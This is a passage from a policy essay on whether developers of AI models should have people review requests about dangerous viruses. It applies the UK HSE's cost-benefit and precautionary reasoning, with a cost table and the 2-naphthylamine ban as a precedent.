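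Suppose a developer is deciding whether to have people check requests about dangerous viruses before its model answers them. Each check costs £10, and reviewers catch half of the dangerous requests. The worst outcome is an attack that kills a million people, a loss valued at £2 trillion.

| Chance that an unchecked request leads to the attack | Harm prevented by one check | *k* needed to require the check |
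|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | £1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 billion | £10 | 1 |
| 1 in a trillion | £1 | 10 |

Nobody knows which row is right, and a record without attacks would not settle the question soon. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300 billion unchecked requests without an attack to be 95% confident that the chance of an attack per request was below 1 in 100 billion. The formula therefore sets no minimum level of review, and an operator could justify full review or none by choosing its estimate of that chance.

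HSE has a procedure for hazards like this. If there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, but its likelihood is too uncertain to estimate, HSE assumes that the harm will occur and concentrates on the consequences. For example, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and control it strictly. Either a sound theory of how the harm could happen or a close resemblance to a known danger is enough to justify this approach. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

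A regulator could apply the same reasoning to AI by requiring a person to approve every request in a defined dangerous category, whatever each check cost. The EU has a similar requirement for biometric matches. The regulator would still have to decide how wide to make the category, and a developer might try to keep requests out of it.

If reviewers caught half of the dangerous requests, reviewing every request would only halve the risk. HSE prefers avoiding a hazard to controlling it, and considers a ban where no control is reliable enough. Britain banned the manufacture and use of the chemical 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it was a potent carcinogen and exposure was very hard to control. A developer might likewise do more good by removing dangerous material from the model's training data, or by having the model refuse the whole category. Reviewers could then concentrate on requests from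 vaccine researchers and others with a legitimate need for an answer.
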